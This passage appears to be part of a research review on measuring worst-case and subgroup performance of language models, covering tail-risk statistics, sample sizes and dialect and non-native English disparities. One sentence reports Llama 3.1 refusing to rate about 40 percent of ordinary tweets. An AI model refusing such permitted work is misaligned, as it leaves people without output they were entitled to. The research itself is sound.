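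One method does not require a list of groups. Researchers choose a set of attributes, such as age, first language and prompt length, and a minimum size α, such as 10 percent of users. The method then finds the highest average loss (a score where higher is worse) among all subpopulations of at least that size that can be defined by any combination of those attributes.

There are infinitely many such subpopulations, but the worst one of size α consists of the people with the highest values of μ, where μ is the average loss for people with a given combination of attributes. Its average loss is the mean of μ over the worst α of the population, which is again conditional value at risk.

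The attributes used to group answers determine which ones count as the worst fifth. If the only attribute is the topic of the request, the worst fifth of the 20 scores in the table is the four for the painkiller request, with a mean of 4.75. If the attributes are so detailed that every answer is its own case, the worst fifth is the four lowest scores, with a mean of 3.75. The mean of 4.75 measures performance on a kind of request, which a developer could try to improve, while 3.75 also reflects one-off bad luck.

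Researchers can't observe μ directly, because each answer has only its own score. The simpler version of the procedure, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, splits the test data in two. Researchers train a program on one part to predict loss from the attributes, apply it to the other part, and average the highest predicted losses. They then swap the parts and average the two results. The 2024 version adds a correction for errors in the predictions.

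Li and colleagues suggest setting the minimum subpopulation size to the share of the smallest group that researchers already want to protect. In the warfarin data, this was the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over, about 5 percent of the total. Alternatively, researchers can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the model's loss stays within that limit. If that size is 40 percent, the model may be failing a very large minority.

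The method is conservative by design, since the worst subpopulation may not match any recognisable community. It also covers only the kinds of people in the test data, so if no Yoruba speakers took part, no subpopulation includes them.

### How many answers a comparison needs

A test that finds no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95 percent upper bound. After 100 answers without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 answers without a failure.

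Comparing two groups takes more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about this many answers from each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates in the two groups | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% accuracy | 290 |
| 1% and 3% failures | 765 |
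| 0.1% and 0.3% failures | 7,830 |

A test large enough to detect a ten-point gap in accuracy would often miss a threefold difference in the rate of severe failures. If failures are ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many answers to detect the same threefold difference.

These figures assume every answer is independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. Suppose the model answers each question five times and half the total variance lies between questions. The required sample then rises from 765 answers to about 2,300, spread over 459 questions. Asking the same questions in both language varieties usually offsets some of this increase.

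The worst-tenth mean also needs a large sample, because it averages only ten of every 100 answers. If scores vary as much within the worst tenth as they do overall, matching the precision of the ordinary mean takes at least ten times as many answers.

### Gaps that appear by chance

With many groups, some will score higher than others by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent for every group and it is tested on 100 questions per group, chance typically moves each group's measured accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Among 20 groups, the highest and lowest scores will on average be 15 points apart.

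| Groups, all with 80% true accuracy | Average gap, 100 questions each | Average gap, 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

Failure rates can look even more unequal across groups when failures are rare. If 20 groups all have a true failure rate of 2 percent and get 100 answers each, the best group will usually have no failures and the worst about five.

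Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, the ratio of best to worst and the variance between groups. All six exaggerated the true differences. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people equally among the groups, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. An audit that compared 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore report more inequality by language than by age even if the true inequality were the same.

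They offer a correction for the variance. The observed variance between groups is on average the true variance plus the sampling variance, which is the part due to chance. The sampling variance for a group with measured accuracy Y on n questions is about Y(1 − Y)/n, so:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of Y(1 − Y)/n

For the 20 groups with 100 questions each, the observed variance would average 16 squared percentage points. The correction subtracts about 16 and leaves roughly zero, the true value. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

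Calculating a margin of error requires a second correction. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws random samples from the existing data and recalculates the result for each. This resampling adds random variation, which inflates the variance again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with 80 percent true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. With one correction, none of the 1,000 bootstrap ranges contained zero. With a second correction for the resampling, 99.7 percent did. When the groups' true accuracy differed, the second correction raised the share of ranges containing the true variance from 68 to 95 percent.

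They then tested a program that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Without correction, it appeared to identify high earners much better in some racial and age groups than in others. With the double correction, the data were also compatible with no difference. The smallest age group made up only 0.1 percent of the test data, or about 15 people, so this result doesn't show that the program worked equally well for every group.

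The formula does not correct the best-to-worst gap. To test that gap, researchers can shuffle the group labels many times and see how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. If all groups answered the same questions, they should shuffle the labels within each question so that differences in difficulty do not affect the result.

### When the worst cases are too rare to count

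Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size may contain none. Researchers can estimate them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under broad conditions, values beyond a high threshold follow one family of curves, so researchers fit a curve from that family to the worst cases they have seen and extend it to more extreme ones.

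Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. Because a single answer shows only whether the model gave out such information that time, they estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each query, even when it was well below 1 percent. They took the ten highest probabilities from a test of 100 to 1,000 queries and transformed them so that the tail formed a nearly straight line. They then extended the line to estimate the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

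The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 34 percent of them were too low. This accuracy is useful for judging whether a failure is likely to appear once millions of people use a model, but it is too coarse for most comparisons between groups, because two groups whose risks differ threefold could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) supports the method when that assumption holds. It split 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests at random and found that estimates from 30 percent of them reliably predicted the worst risks in the rest. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that the estimated probability of 12 models using extreme amounts of computing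 resources varied substantially with the kind of prompt. A forecast based on SAE prompts may therefore be wrong for dialect speakers.

Comparing the shapes of two tails is harder still. The shape, written ξ, describes how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of text from Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise in its input. With 2,000 prompts, ξ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916. According to Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 tail cases per group, or about 31,400 prompts if the tail is the worst 5 percent.

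A fixed limit on scores can also distort the estimates. This happened with the toxicity scores, which ran from 0 to 1, because the worst texts piled up near 1. After Zhou stretched out the scale, the tails of all four models, which had looked heavy, turned out to be light. Tail shape added no information about these models beyond the mean and the average of the worst tenth. Quality scores from 1 to 10 have the same kind of limit. An answer can't score below 1, so the remaining unknown is how often the lowest scores occur, which can be found by counting if there are enough answers.

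Extreme value theory works better for measures whose scores don't pile up at the highest or lowest possible value. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to programs that make decisions about people. They changed only each person's recorded race and measured how much the predicted chance of a high income changed. On average, the white and Black groups differed by 0.07, but the largest disadvantage expected in the next 1,000 cases was 0.14 for white people and 0.42 for Black people. The data contained too few extreme cases, so Monjezi and colleagues used a generative model to invent more people. The accuracy of their estimates therefore depends on how realistic those invented people are. The researchers also found that methods for reducing average bias sometimes made the worst cases worse.

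### Bounds with a guarantee

A measured worst-tenth mean is an estimate, and the true value may be worse. Several methods put a limit on how much worse, at a chosen confidence level, without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. They extend the 3/n rule. Under that rule, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of the next answer being worse than the worst of n answers so far is at most about 3/n, for any model and any distribution of scores.

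Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, apply this reasoning to every rank at once:

1. Sort the n losses from the test, from lowest to highest.
2. For each one, calculate a minimum for the share of all future losses that will be no higher. Choose these minimums so that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is usually 5 or 10 percent.
3. Assume the worst about everything the minimums leave open. Future losses between two observed values count as the higher value, and those beyond the last minimum count as the largest possible loss.
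4. Average the result over the worst tenth.

The true worst-tenth loss is then no higher than this figure with probability at least 1 − δ. The same calculation also bounds the mean, the median and any other quantile, and all these bounds hold simultaneously. To compare several models on the same data, Snell and colleagues divide δ by the number of models.

The resulting estimate is cautious, especially in small tests. The simplest way to carry out step 2 lowers every observed share by √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 200 answers and δ = 5 percent, that is 8.7 percentage points, so the calculation must assign nearly all of the worst tenth the worst possible score. Shrinking the reduction to 1 point takes about 15,000 answers. Snell and colleagues use a method that gives tighter bounds in the tail, but it can't make up for a lack of data.

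Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, extend the approach to inequality between groups and between individuals. To bound the difference between two groups, they calculate an upper and a lower bound for each group and take the largest difference these allow. For individuals, they can bound the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is half the average difference between two randomly chosen people's losses, divided by the mean loss. It is 0 if everyone has the same loss and approaches 1 if one person bears all the loss. For the 20 scores above, with loss defined as 10 minus the score, it is 0.42.

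Deng and colleagues tested a program that detects toxic comments, using comments that mentioned Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The loss ran from 0 to 1. With 100 comments per group, the largest observed difference between group medians was 0.00004, but the tightest guaranteed limit on that difference was 0.016, and the simplest method gave a limit of 0.91. For comments that mentioned Black women, the best limit on the average loss in the worst quarter was 0.86, which is too close to the maximum of 1 to show much about that group's tail quality.

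A newer method, from *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026), is less cautious. It uses the sorted test losses to divide the scale into bins. Every possible way of distributing a batch of future losses among the bins is equally likely, whatever the model, so the researchers can calculate directly how bad the batch might be. They tested the method on programs that find tumours, label images and recognise emotions in text, using 200 examples to set each limit. Older guaranteed methods stayed within the limit in all 1,000 trials, so they were stricter than necessary. A method whose guarantee holds only for very large samples stayed within the limit about 84 percent of the time, which was too seldom to meet the target. The new method met the target and came up to 79 percent closer to the chosen limit than the alternatives.

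### How a change in users breaks the guarantee

All these bounds assume that the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. If a company tests a chatbot mainly on Standard American English prompts and then launches it in Nigeria, the bounds no longer apply, however many prompts the company tested.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. They used scores for about 40,000 ordinary chatbot queries to calculate an upper limit on the median toxicity of answers to deliberately harmful queries. The limit was supposed to hold with 95 percent confidence, but it was 0.00078 and the actual median was slightly higher, at 0.00083.

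Zollo and colleagues corrected the bound using a sample of the new queries, which did not need scores. They first trained a program to tell old queries from new ones, and used it to estimate how much more common each type was among the new. They then kept old queries at random, with a higher chance for the types that were more common among the new, and calculated the bound from those. After allowing for errors in the estimates, they got a bound of 0.015, which held but was almost 19 times the actual figure.

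The repair also discards data. If some type of query is 20 times more common among the new users, only about a twentieth of the old queries remain, so a test of 2,000 queries shrinks to 100. The repair can adjust for a rise in AAE prompts from 2 to 20 percent, but not for a rise from zero, because the old data must contain some queries of that type to keep.

It also assumes that the same query would get equally good answers before and after the change. That assumption fails if the developer updates the model. It can also fail if the new users mean something different by the same words, because an answer that suited the old users may then be wrong.

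A guarantee for all users together need not protect any particular group. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues looked for chatbot instructions that would keep at least 92.5 percent of answers below a toxicity limit. If speakers of African American English (AAE) made up 5 percent of users, every answer they received could exceed the limit and the chatbot could still pass. Protecting them requires a separate bound for AAE speakers, and the sample size for that bound is the number of answers from that group alone.

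## Do dialect speakers get less consistent answers?

To measure whether a model is less consistent with speakers of African American English (AAE), researchers need several answers to each question in both AAE and Standard American English (SAE). Most dialect studies collect only one answer per question, but *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) collected ten.

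### Ten answers to every question

The questions came mainly from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 Turbo first turned each one into a message that a user might send. A language model then converted the message into AAE by following 11 grammatical rules, such as dropping "are" from "we are better than before". The researchers left out spellings that imitate pronunciation, such as "dat" for "that". Seven models received both versions at temperature 0.7, with instructions to explain their reasoning in SAE and then choose an option. The number of questions is 100 in the paper's main text but 63 in an appendix.

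| Model | Answer entropy, SAE | Answer entropy, AAE | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 75% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.10 | 72% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.24 | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.84 | 79% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.95 | 78% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 1.09 | 59% | 50% |

Every model answered the AAE questions less consistently and less accurately. Zhou and colleagues do not name the unit of entropy, but only bits fit the figures. Ten answers split nine to one have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and ten split seven to three have 0.88 bits. GPT-4's rise in entropy from 0.54 to 0.90 is roughly equivalent to moving from the first split to the second on every question. The same averages could also come from total agreement on some questions and wide disagreement on others.

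The explanations also varied slightly more in AAE. The researchers compared every pair of the ten explanations with BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. The average score was 0.02 to 0.04 lower in AAE, with all scores between 0.81 and 0.89.

In a larger test, with 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic puzzles, the loss of accuracy on AAE questions depended on the subject. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85 to 71 percent in social science and from 80 to 69 percent in the humanities, but only from 64 to 62 percent on the puzzles. All seven models also explained their answers to AAE questions in simpler language. This unequal treatment is separate from the loss of accuracy, and some readers might prefer the simpler language.

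### Is the extra variation just lower accuracy?

The extra variation could simply reflect the extra mistakes, because entropy tends to rise as accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues do not adjust for this, but their figures allow two rough checks.

One is to compare a model's AAE answers with another model's SAE answers at about the same accuracy.

| AAE answers | SAE answers at similar accuracy | Difference in entropy |
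|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (76% accuracy, entropy 0.90) | GPT-3.5 (75%, 0.61) | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 (58%, 1.10) | Mistral (59%, 0.71) | +0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 (63%, 0.91) | Llama 3.2 (61%, 0.97) | −0.06 |

In two of the three pairs, the AAE answers vary much more than accuracy would explain, and in the third they vary slightly less. But each pair compares two different models, and some models answer less consistently than others in any dialect. Mistral and Llama 3.2 were almost equally accurate in SAE, yet their entropies were 0.71 and 0.97. Dialect cannot explain this gap of 0.26, which is nearly as large as the 0.29 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

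The other check compares results within one model. Under Wang's rough benchmark, run-to-run variability is proportional to m(1 − m), where m is accuracy. For GPT-4, m(1 − m) rises from 0.106 to 0.182, or by 73 percent.

| Model | Rise expected from lower accuracy | Actual rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 28% |
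| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | 105% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 54% |

For six of the seven models, entropy rose more than expected. The expected figures are somewhat too low because m(1 − m) leaves out the entropy added when wrong answers spread over several options. This omission might account for much of the difference for Llama 3.2, but probably not for Qwen, Gemma or Mistral.

GPT-4 is the exception, because its entropy rose about as much as its lower accuracy would predict. The most capable model in the experiment therefore provides the weakest evidence of extra instability. The comparison with GPT-3.5 suggests the opposite, and determining which is right would require GPT-4's success rate on each question in each variety. The published table also gives no margins of error, and 63 or 100 questions is a small sample.

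### When models rate what people write

A second study with repeated runs tested how models judge AAE text rather than how they answer its writer. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real tweets in AAE, which they call African American Vernacular English. Crowdworkers had rewritten each tweet in SAE for an earlier project. Three models rated the tweets five times on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, using a scale from 1 to 5.

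The researchers then measured how often a model gave the same rating across the five runs. All three models were less consistent for the AAE tweets than for the SAE tweets. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same rating for 53 to 71 percent of the SAE tweets, depending on the trait, and for 37 to 56 percent of the AAE tweets. On intelligence, it did so for 71 percent in SAE and 56 percent in AAE. Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent in both varieties, and on determination it fell from 21 percent in SAE to 5 percent in AAE. GPT-4.0-mini, presumably GPT-4o mini, ranged from 17 to 39 percent across the two varieties.

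There is no correct rating for a tweet, so lower accuracy can't explain this gap. But the scale itself could, because ratings near either end have less room to vary. If the SAE tweets nearly always got a 1 for stupidity, their ratings would vary little for that reason alone. This doesn't seem to explain DeepSeek's gap on intelligence. When it rated the tweets in pairs, its average was 2.9 for SAE and 2.3 for AAE, and neither is close to the end of the scale.

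Two details weaken the result. Kondapally and colleagues report that they made small changes to the prompts between runs, so their measure may combine variation between runs with variation caused by wording. Llama 3.1 also refused to rate about 40 percent of the tweets when shown them one at a time, slightly more often for tweets in AAE, and the researchers excluded those refusals.

The AAE tweets also got worse ratings on average, especially when a model saw both versions side by side. An employer who used a model to screen written applications could therefore disadvantage AAE writers twice, because their scores would tend to be lower and would depend more on which run the employer used. Cooper and colleagues found this kind of arbitrariness in classifiers.

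### What one answer per question can show

Other dialect studies are larger, but they ask each question only once in each variety, so they can show only where a model's answers change with the wording.

Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning for *One Language, Many Gaps* (2024), published in final form in 2025 as *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. The rewriters kept all numbers, names and code unchanged, and other speakers checked that the results sounded natural. At temperature 0, average accuracy across 13 models fell from 60 percent in SAE to 53 percent in AAE. GPT-4o fell from 83 to 72 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87 to 81, and o1, an early reasoning model, from 89 to 87.

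Most of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy came from the planning questions, which list the steps of a project, such as buying bait and driving to a lake, and ask for the shortest time in which someone could finish them all. GPT-4o got 78 percent of these right in SAE and 31 percent in AAE. They made up a fifth of the test but accounted for about four-fifths of the total drop, so the average drop of 12 points understates the effect on planning questions and overstates it on the rest.

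On the planning questions, telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy from 31 to 66 percent in AAE but barely changed it in SAE, where it went from 78 to 76 percent. GPT-4o could therefore solve many AAE problems that it got wrong without the instruction. The same instruction helped Llama 3 70B in both dialects, raising its planning accuracy by 36 points in SAE and 28 in AAE.

Lin and colleagues also came close to measuring consistency directly. They tested five models at higher temperatures and drew three answers to each question, but published only the average gap in accuracy, which doesn't show whether the three answers disagreed more often in AAE. That gap shrank for GPT-4o as the temperature rose and changed little for the other models.

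### Answers that change in both directions

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on six varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern. A program rewrote questions from three tests to follow each variety's grammatical rules.

The paper highlights results on questions that a model had already answered correctly in Standard American English (SAE). On MMLU, accuracy on those questions fell by 7.7 to 21.6 points when they were asked in African American and Singaporean English. Selecting only questions the model got right inflates the drop, and the study has no baseline from repeating or rewording the questions in SAE to correct for this.

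Comparing the selected questions with the full test makes the result clearer. The table shows approximate numbers, calculated from the published percentages, for the 11,182 MMLU questions that the program could convert into AAE.

| Model | Right in SAE | Right answers that became wrong in AAE | Wrong answers that became right in AAE | Right in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,950 | 610 | 400 | 7,740 |
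| Gemma 2B | 3,810 | 590 | 610 | 3,820 |

About 1,000 of GPT-4o mini's answers changed between right and wrong, but its accuracy fell by only about 2 points because many of the changes cancelled out. Even more of Gemma 2B's answers changed, yet its accuracy stayed at 34 percent, so an audit that compared only mean accuracy would show no gap between SAE and AAE.

The figures show only that average scores can be equal even when a tenth of the answers differ. They don't prove that AAE speakers get less stable answers from Gemma. Random guessing among four options scores 25 percent, so Gemma was probably guessing often, and any rewording of the questions might have changed just as many answers.

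Small changes caused some of the errors. GPT-4o mini correctly answered no to "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", but answered yes when the program replaced "is there" with "is it", as several varieties allow. In the American varieties they examined, Pan and colleagues found that this rule, the use of "y'all", and the omission of "is" or "are" before a noun each accounted for most of the loss on questions where it applied.

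### Dialects of Vietnamese

The same pattern appears outside English. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions of Vietnam rewrite 400 questions from standard Vietnamese into their own dialects. The tasks included recognising emotions in social media posts and finding answers in a passage. Ten models answered each version once, with sampling switched off to minimise random variation. Nine were open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the tenth was GPT-4o.

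Scores fell by 2.8 points on average, but the change varied widely by region. They fell by 6.2 points for the dialect spoken from Quang Binh to Hue and by 4.7 for the dialect spoken just north of there, but rose by 0.4 for the Northern dialect. The Northern result suggests that rewriting a question does not in itself lower scores, but it is a weak control because standard Vietnamese is based on Northern speech and those rewrites changed relatively little.

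Tran and colleagues also counted harmful flips, questions that a model answered correctly in standard Vietnamese but wrongly in a dialect. For the four Central dialects, 6.5 percent of all questions were harmful flips, but scores fell by only about 4 points on average. This is probably because some answers that were wrong in standard Vietnamese were right in dialect, as in the English study, although one of the tasks was scored differently for the two figures.

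Reviewers found that 6.5 percent of the rewrites had lost some of the original meaning. The rate of harmful flips happens to be the same, so faulty rewrites could have caused many of those flips.

Among the ten models, GPT-4o scored highest in standard Vietnamese, at 78 percent, and lost only about 1 point on average in the dialects. Vistral, a model adapted for Vietnamese, lost only 1.5 points, but it scored 51 percent in standard Vietnamese, so it performed about equally poorly in all the regions.

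### How realistic are the test prompts?

The most serious objection to this research is that few of the prompts came from people who needed an answer. Programs or language models wrote many of them, and those prompts may be harder to understand than anything a dialect speaker would type.

In one example Zhou and colleagues give from their data, the original question asked which statement about a remote procedure call (a way for one program to run code on another computer) is true. The AAE version asked, "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?" One option said that such a call cannot use procedures "implemented in a different language", meaning a programming language. The AAE version said it "can't holler at procedures made in a foreign language". Scattered answers to this question may result from the bad conversion rather than from AAE.

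To estimate how common such problems were, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo translate 100 converted questions back into SAE. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo then compared the results with the originals and found no difference in meaning for 93.7 percent. Even if the other 6.3 percent each added the 2-bit maximum for four options, they would raise the average by only 0.13 bits, about a third of the typical rise of 0.37. But translating the questions back may have fixed some ambiguities, in which case the true share of faulty questions is higher.

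Native speakers found the conversions fairly realistic, rating them 8.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 for an earlier method. They preferred the new conversions to the earlier ones about three times out of four. However, the 15 raters judged everyday sentences written by GPT-4, not computer science exam questions, which are harder to put into natural AAE.

The program that Pan and colleagues used applies rare grammatical features more often than speakers do, as a deliberate stress test. When Lin and colleagues added more AAE features to a question, models generally did worse. A person who drops an occasional "is" would therefore probably lose less accuracy than the studies suggest.

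Rule-based prompts can also understate the problem. When Lin and colleagues applied as many grammatical rules as possible to the SAE questions, most models still did better on the results than on the versions AAE speakers had written. The researchers also added typos to the SAE questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE ones. The larger models still did better on the questions with typos, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the loss. Part of it seemed to come from phrases that no grammatical rule would produce, such as "wrap it up" for putting an answer in the required format.

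People hired to rewrite questions in their dialect may use more of it than they would in a message to a chatbot, and they may add chatty phrases that make a task harder to follow in any variety of English. For example, one rewrite changed the opening of a programming question from "Check if in given list of numbers" to "Aight, Listen. Say you got a list of numbers yeah?"

Even real text can overrepresent dialect features. The tweets in Kondapally and colleagues' study came from a set that earlier researchers had filtered to keep only tweets with an estimated 99.9 percent chance of being AAE. This filter favours tweets with many dialect features.

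### Text that speakers wrote for their own purposes

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English, including AAE, Nigerian, Indian and Scottish English. The messages were letters, social media posts and texts that people had written to each other or to the public, not artificial dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to them, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies.

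Replies to the other eight varieties were worse than replies to standard American and British English, by 25 percent for demeaning content, 19 percent for stereotyping and 15 percent for condescension. Raters also judged the models' comprehension to be 9 percent worse. Artificial prompts can't explain these differences, so at least some dialect speakers get worse answers to text they would really write.

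The study has the opposite weakness to the others, because its messages differed in topic and type between varieties. The AAE sample came from Twitter, for example, and the Kenyan sample from personal letters, so some of the gap could come from these differences. The ratings are also averages, and they don't show whether a second reply to the same message would have been better or worse.

So far, only the study of tweet ratings has used both real text and repeated runs, and the models in it were not answering users. The direct evidence that AAE speakers get less consistent answers comes from Zhou and colleagues' converted questions. A stronger test would use questions that AAE speakers had sent to a chatbot, along with several SAE restatements of each question by the same person, and would involve sending every version many times.

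### Have newer models closed the gap?

All of these studies, even the papers from 2026, tested models from 2023 to early 2025, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones. Some results suggest that the accuracy gap shrinks as models improve. In Lin and colleagues' test, o1's accuracy fell by less than 3 points in AAE, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. On the planning questions, it fell by less than 2 points, compared with 47 for GPT-4o. On the Vietnamese dialects, GPT-4o lost less accuracy than most of the smaller models.

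The gap may have shrunk partly because the tests became too easy. A model that gets 94 percent of the SAE planning questions right, as o1 did, may be capable enough that unfamiliar phrasing no longer affects its answers. Harder questions could bring the gap back.

Better models did not reduce every kind of unequal treatment. When Fleisig and colleagues asked the models to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 and seemed warmer, but its replies contained 18 percent more stereotyping.

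Consistency may improve more slowly than accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was 13 percentage points more accurate in AAE than GPT-3.5, but its answers varied almost as much, with an entropy of 0.90 compared with 0.91 for GPT-3.5.

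## What kind of answers do non-native writers get?

Research on non-native writers of English has mostly measured average quality, so it offers less direct evidence about consistency than the dialect studies do. Some experiments change the English in the prompt, while others keep the question the same and tell the model that the user is not a native speaker. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, as Claude 3 Sonnet did in a study that used both.

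### The same request at different levels of fluency

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started with requests that real people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, such as for help with an email or a story. A language model, Qwen3-32B, translated each request into English several times, imitating writers of different ability. Its instructions set a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, which come from a rubric for grading learners' essays:

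- Content is how relevant and well developed the ideas are.
- Organisation is how logically they follow one another.
- Vocabulary covers the range and choice of words.
- Language use covers grammar and sentence construction.
- Mechanics covers spelling, punctuation and capital letters.

One translation at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In a more fluent version of the same request, the friend is "going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

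The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 prompts. The researchers sent a random 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. They gave the judge a fluent translation of each request instead of the prompt the models had received, so the scores depended on how well an answer served what the user meant.

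Each extra point of fluency on a single dimension was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality, after adjusting for prompt and answer length and for model size and family. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and language use. The analysis left out organisation because its scores overlapped too much with the others. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the fluency effects are additive, a writer who is one point more fluent on all four remaining dimensions gains at least a quarter of a point, more than the gain from the larger model.

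The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate test of three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B), prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways. Someone who asks for help with a formal letter because they know few formal words may therefore get a letter that isn't formal enough. Prompts with worse grammar and mechanics, however, tended to get slightly better-written answers.

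The judge's quality scores are only moderately reliable. On 100 answers, they had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters. The content dimension also measures more than English proficiency. A prompt with vague, undeveloped ideas gives the model less information, whoever wrote it, and the judge then marks the answer against a fuller version of the request. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some information was lost.

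Even if the judge scored every answer correctly, an average loss of 0.14 points wouldn't show how the losses were distributed. The judge scored in whole numbers, so no single answer could lose 0.14 points. One answer in seven could have lost a point, or 3.5 percent of answers could have fallen from 5 to 1. A regression on averages gives the same result in both cases. The researchers could distinguish them by testing whether less fluent prompts get more answers that score 1 or 2. That test still wouldn't measure run-to-run variability, because each model answered each prompt only once, at temperature 0.

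### Simulated beginners and real writers

Newer and larger models are also affected. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used one program to rewrite test questions as beginners might write them, with patterns typical of eight first languages, and another to add typing errors. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that the dialect studies also used.

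| Model | Standard English | Beginner's English, average of eight first languages | Standard English with heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% |

GPT-5.2 lost 15 points on beginner's English, more than the much smaller Qwen model did. In the dialect studies, by contrast, the most capable models usually lost the least. This may be because the rewriting damaged the beginner's English questions. An exam question about law or physics needs technical terms that a beginner doesn't know, and no model can answer it reliably if the program has replaced them. *Trans-EnV* (2025), which introduced the rewriting program, reports that for most of the language models that did the rewriting, human annotators judged over 90 percent of the changes valid. But a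 small loss of meaning at each step could add up over a whole question.

How much imperfect English harms answers depends on the model and the task. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78 to 64 percent with beginner's English, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by less than 1 point. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that errors in a prompt made models worse at following instructions but did not reduce the quality of their translations.

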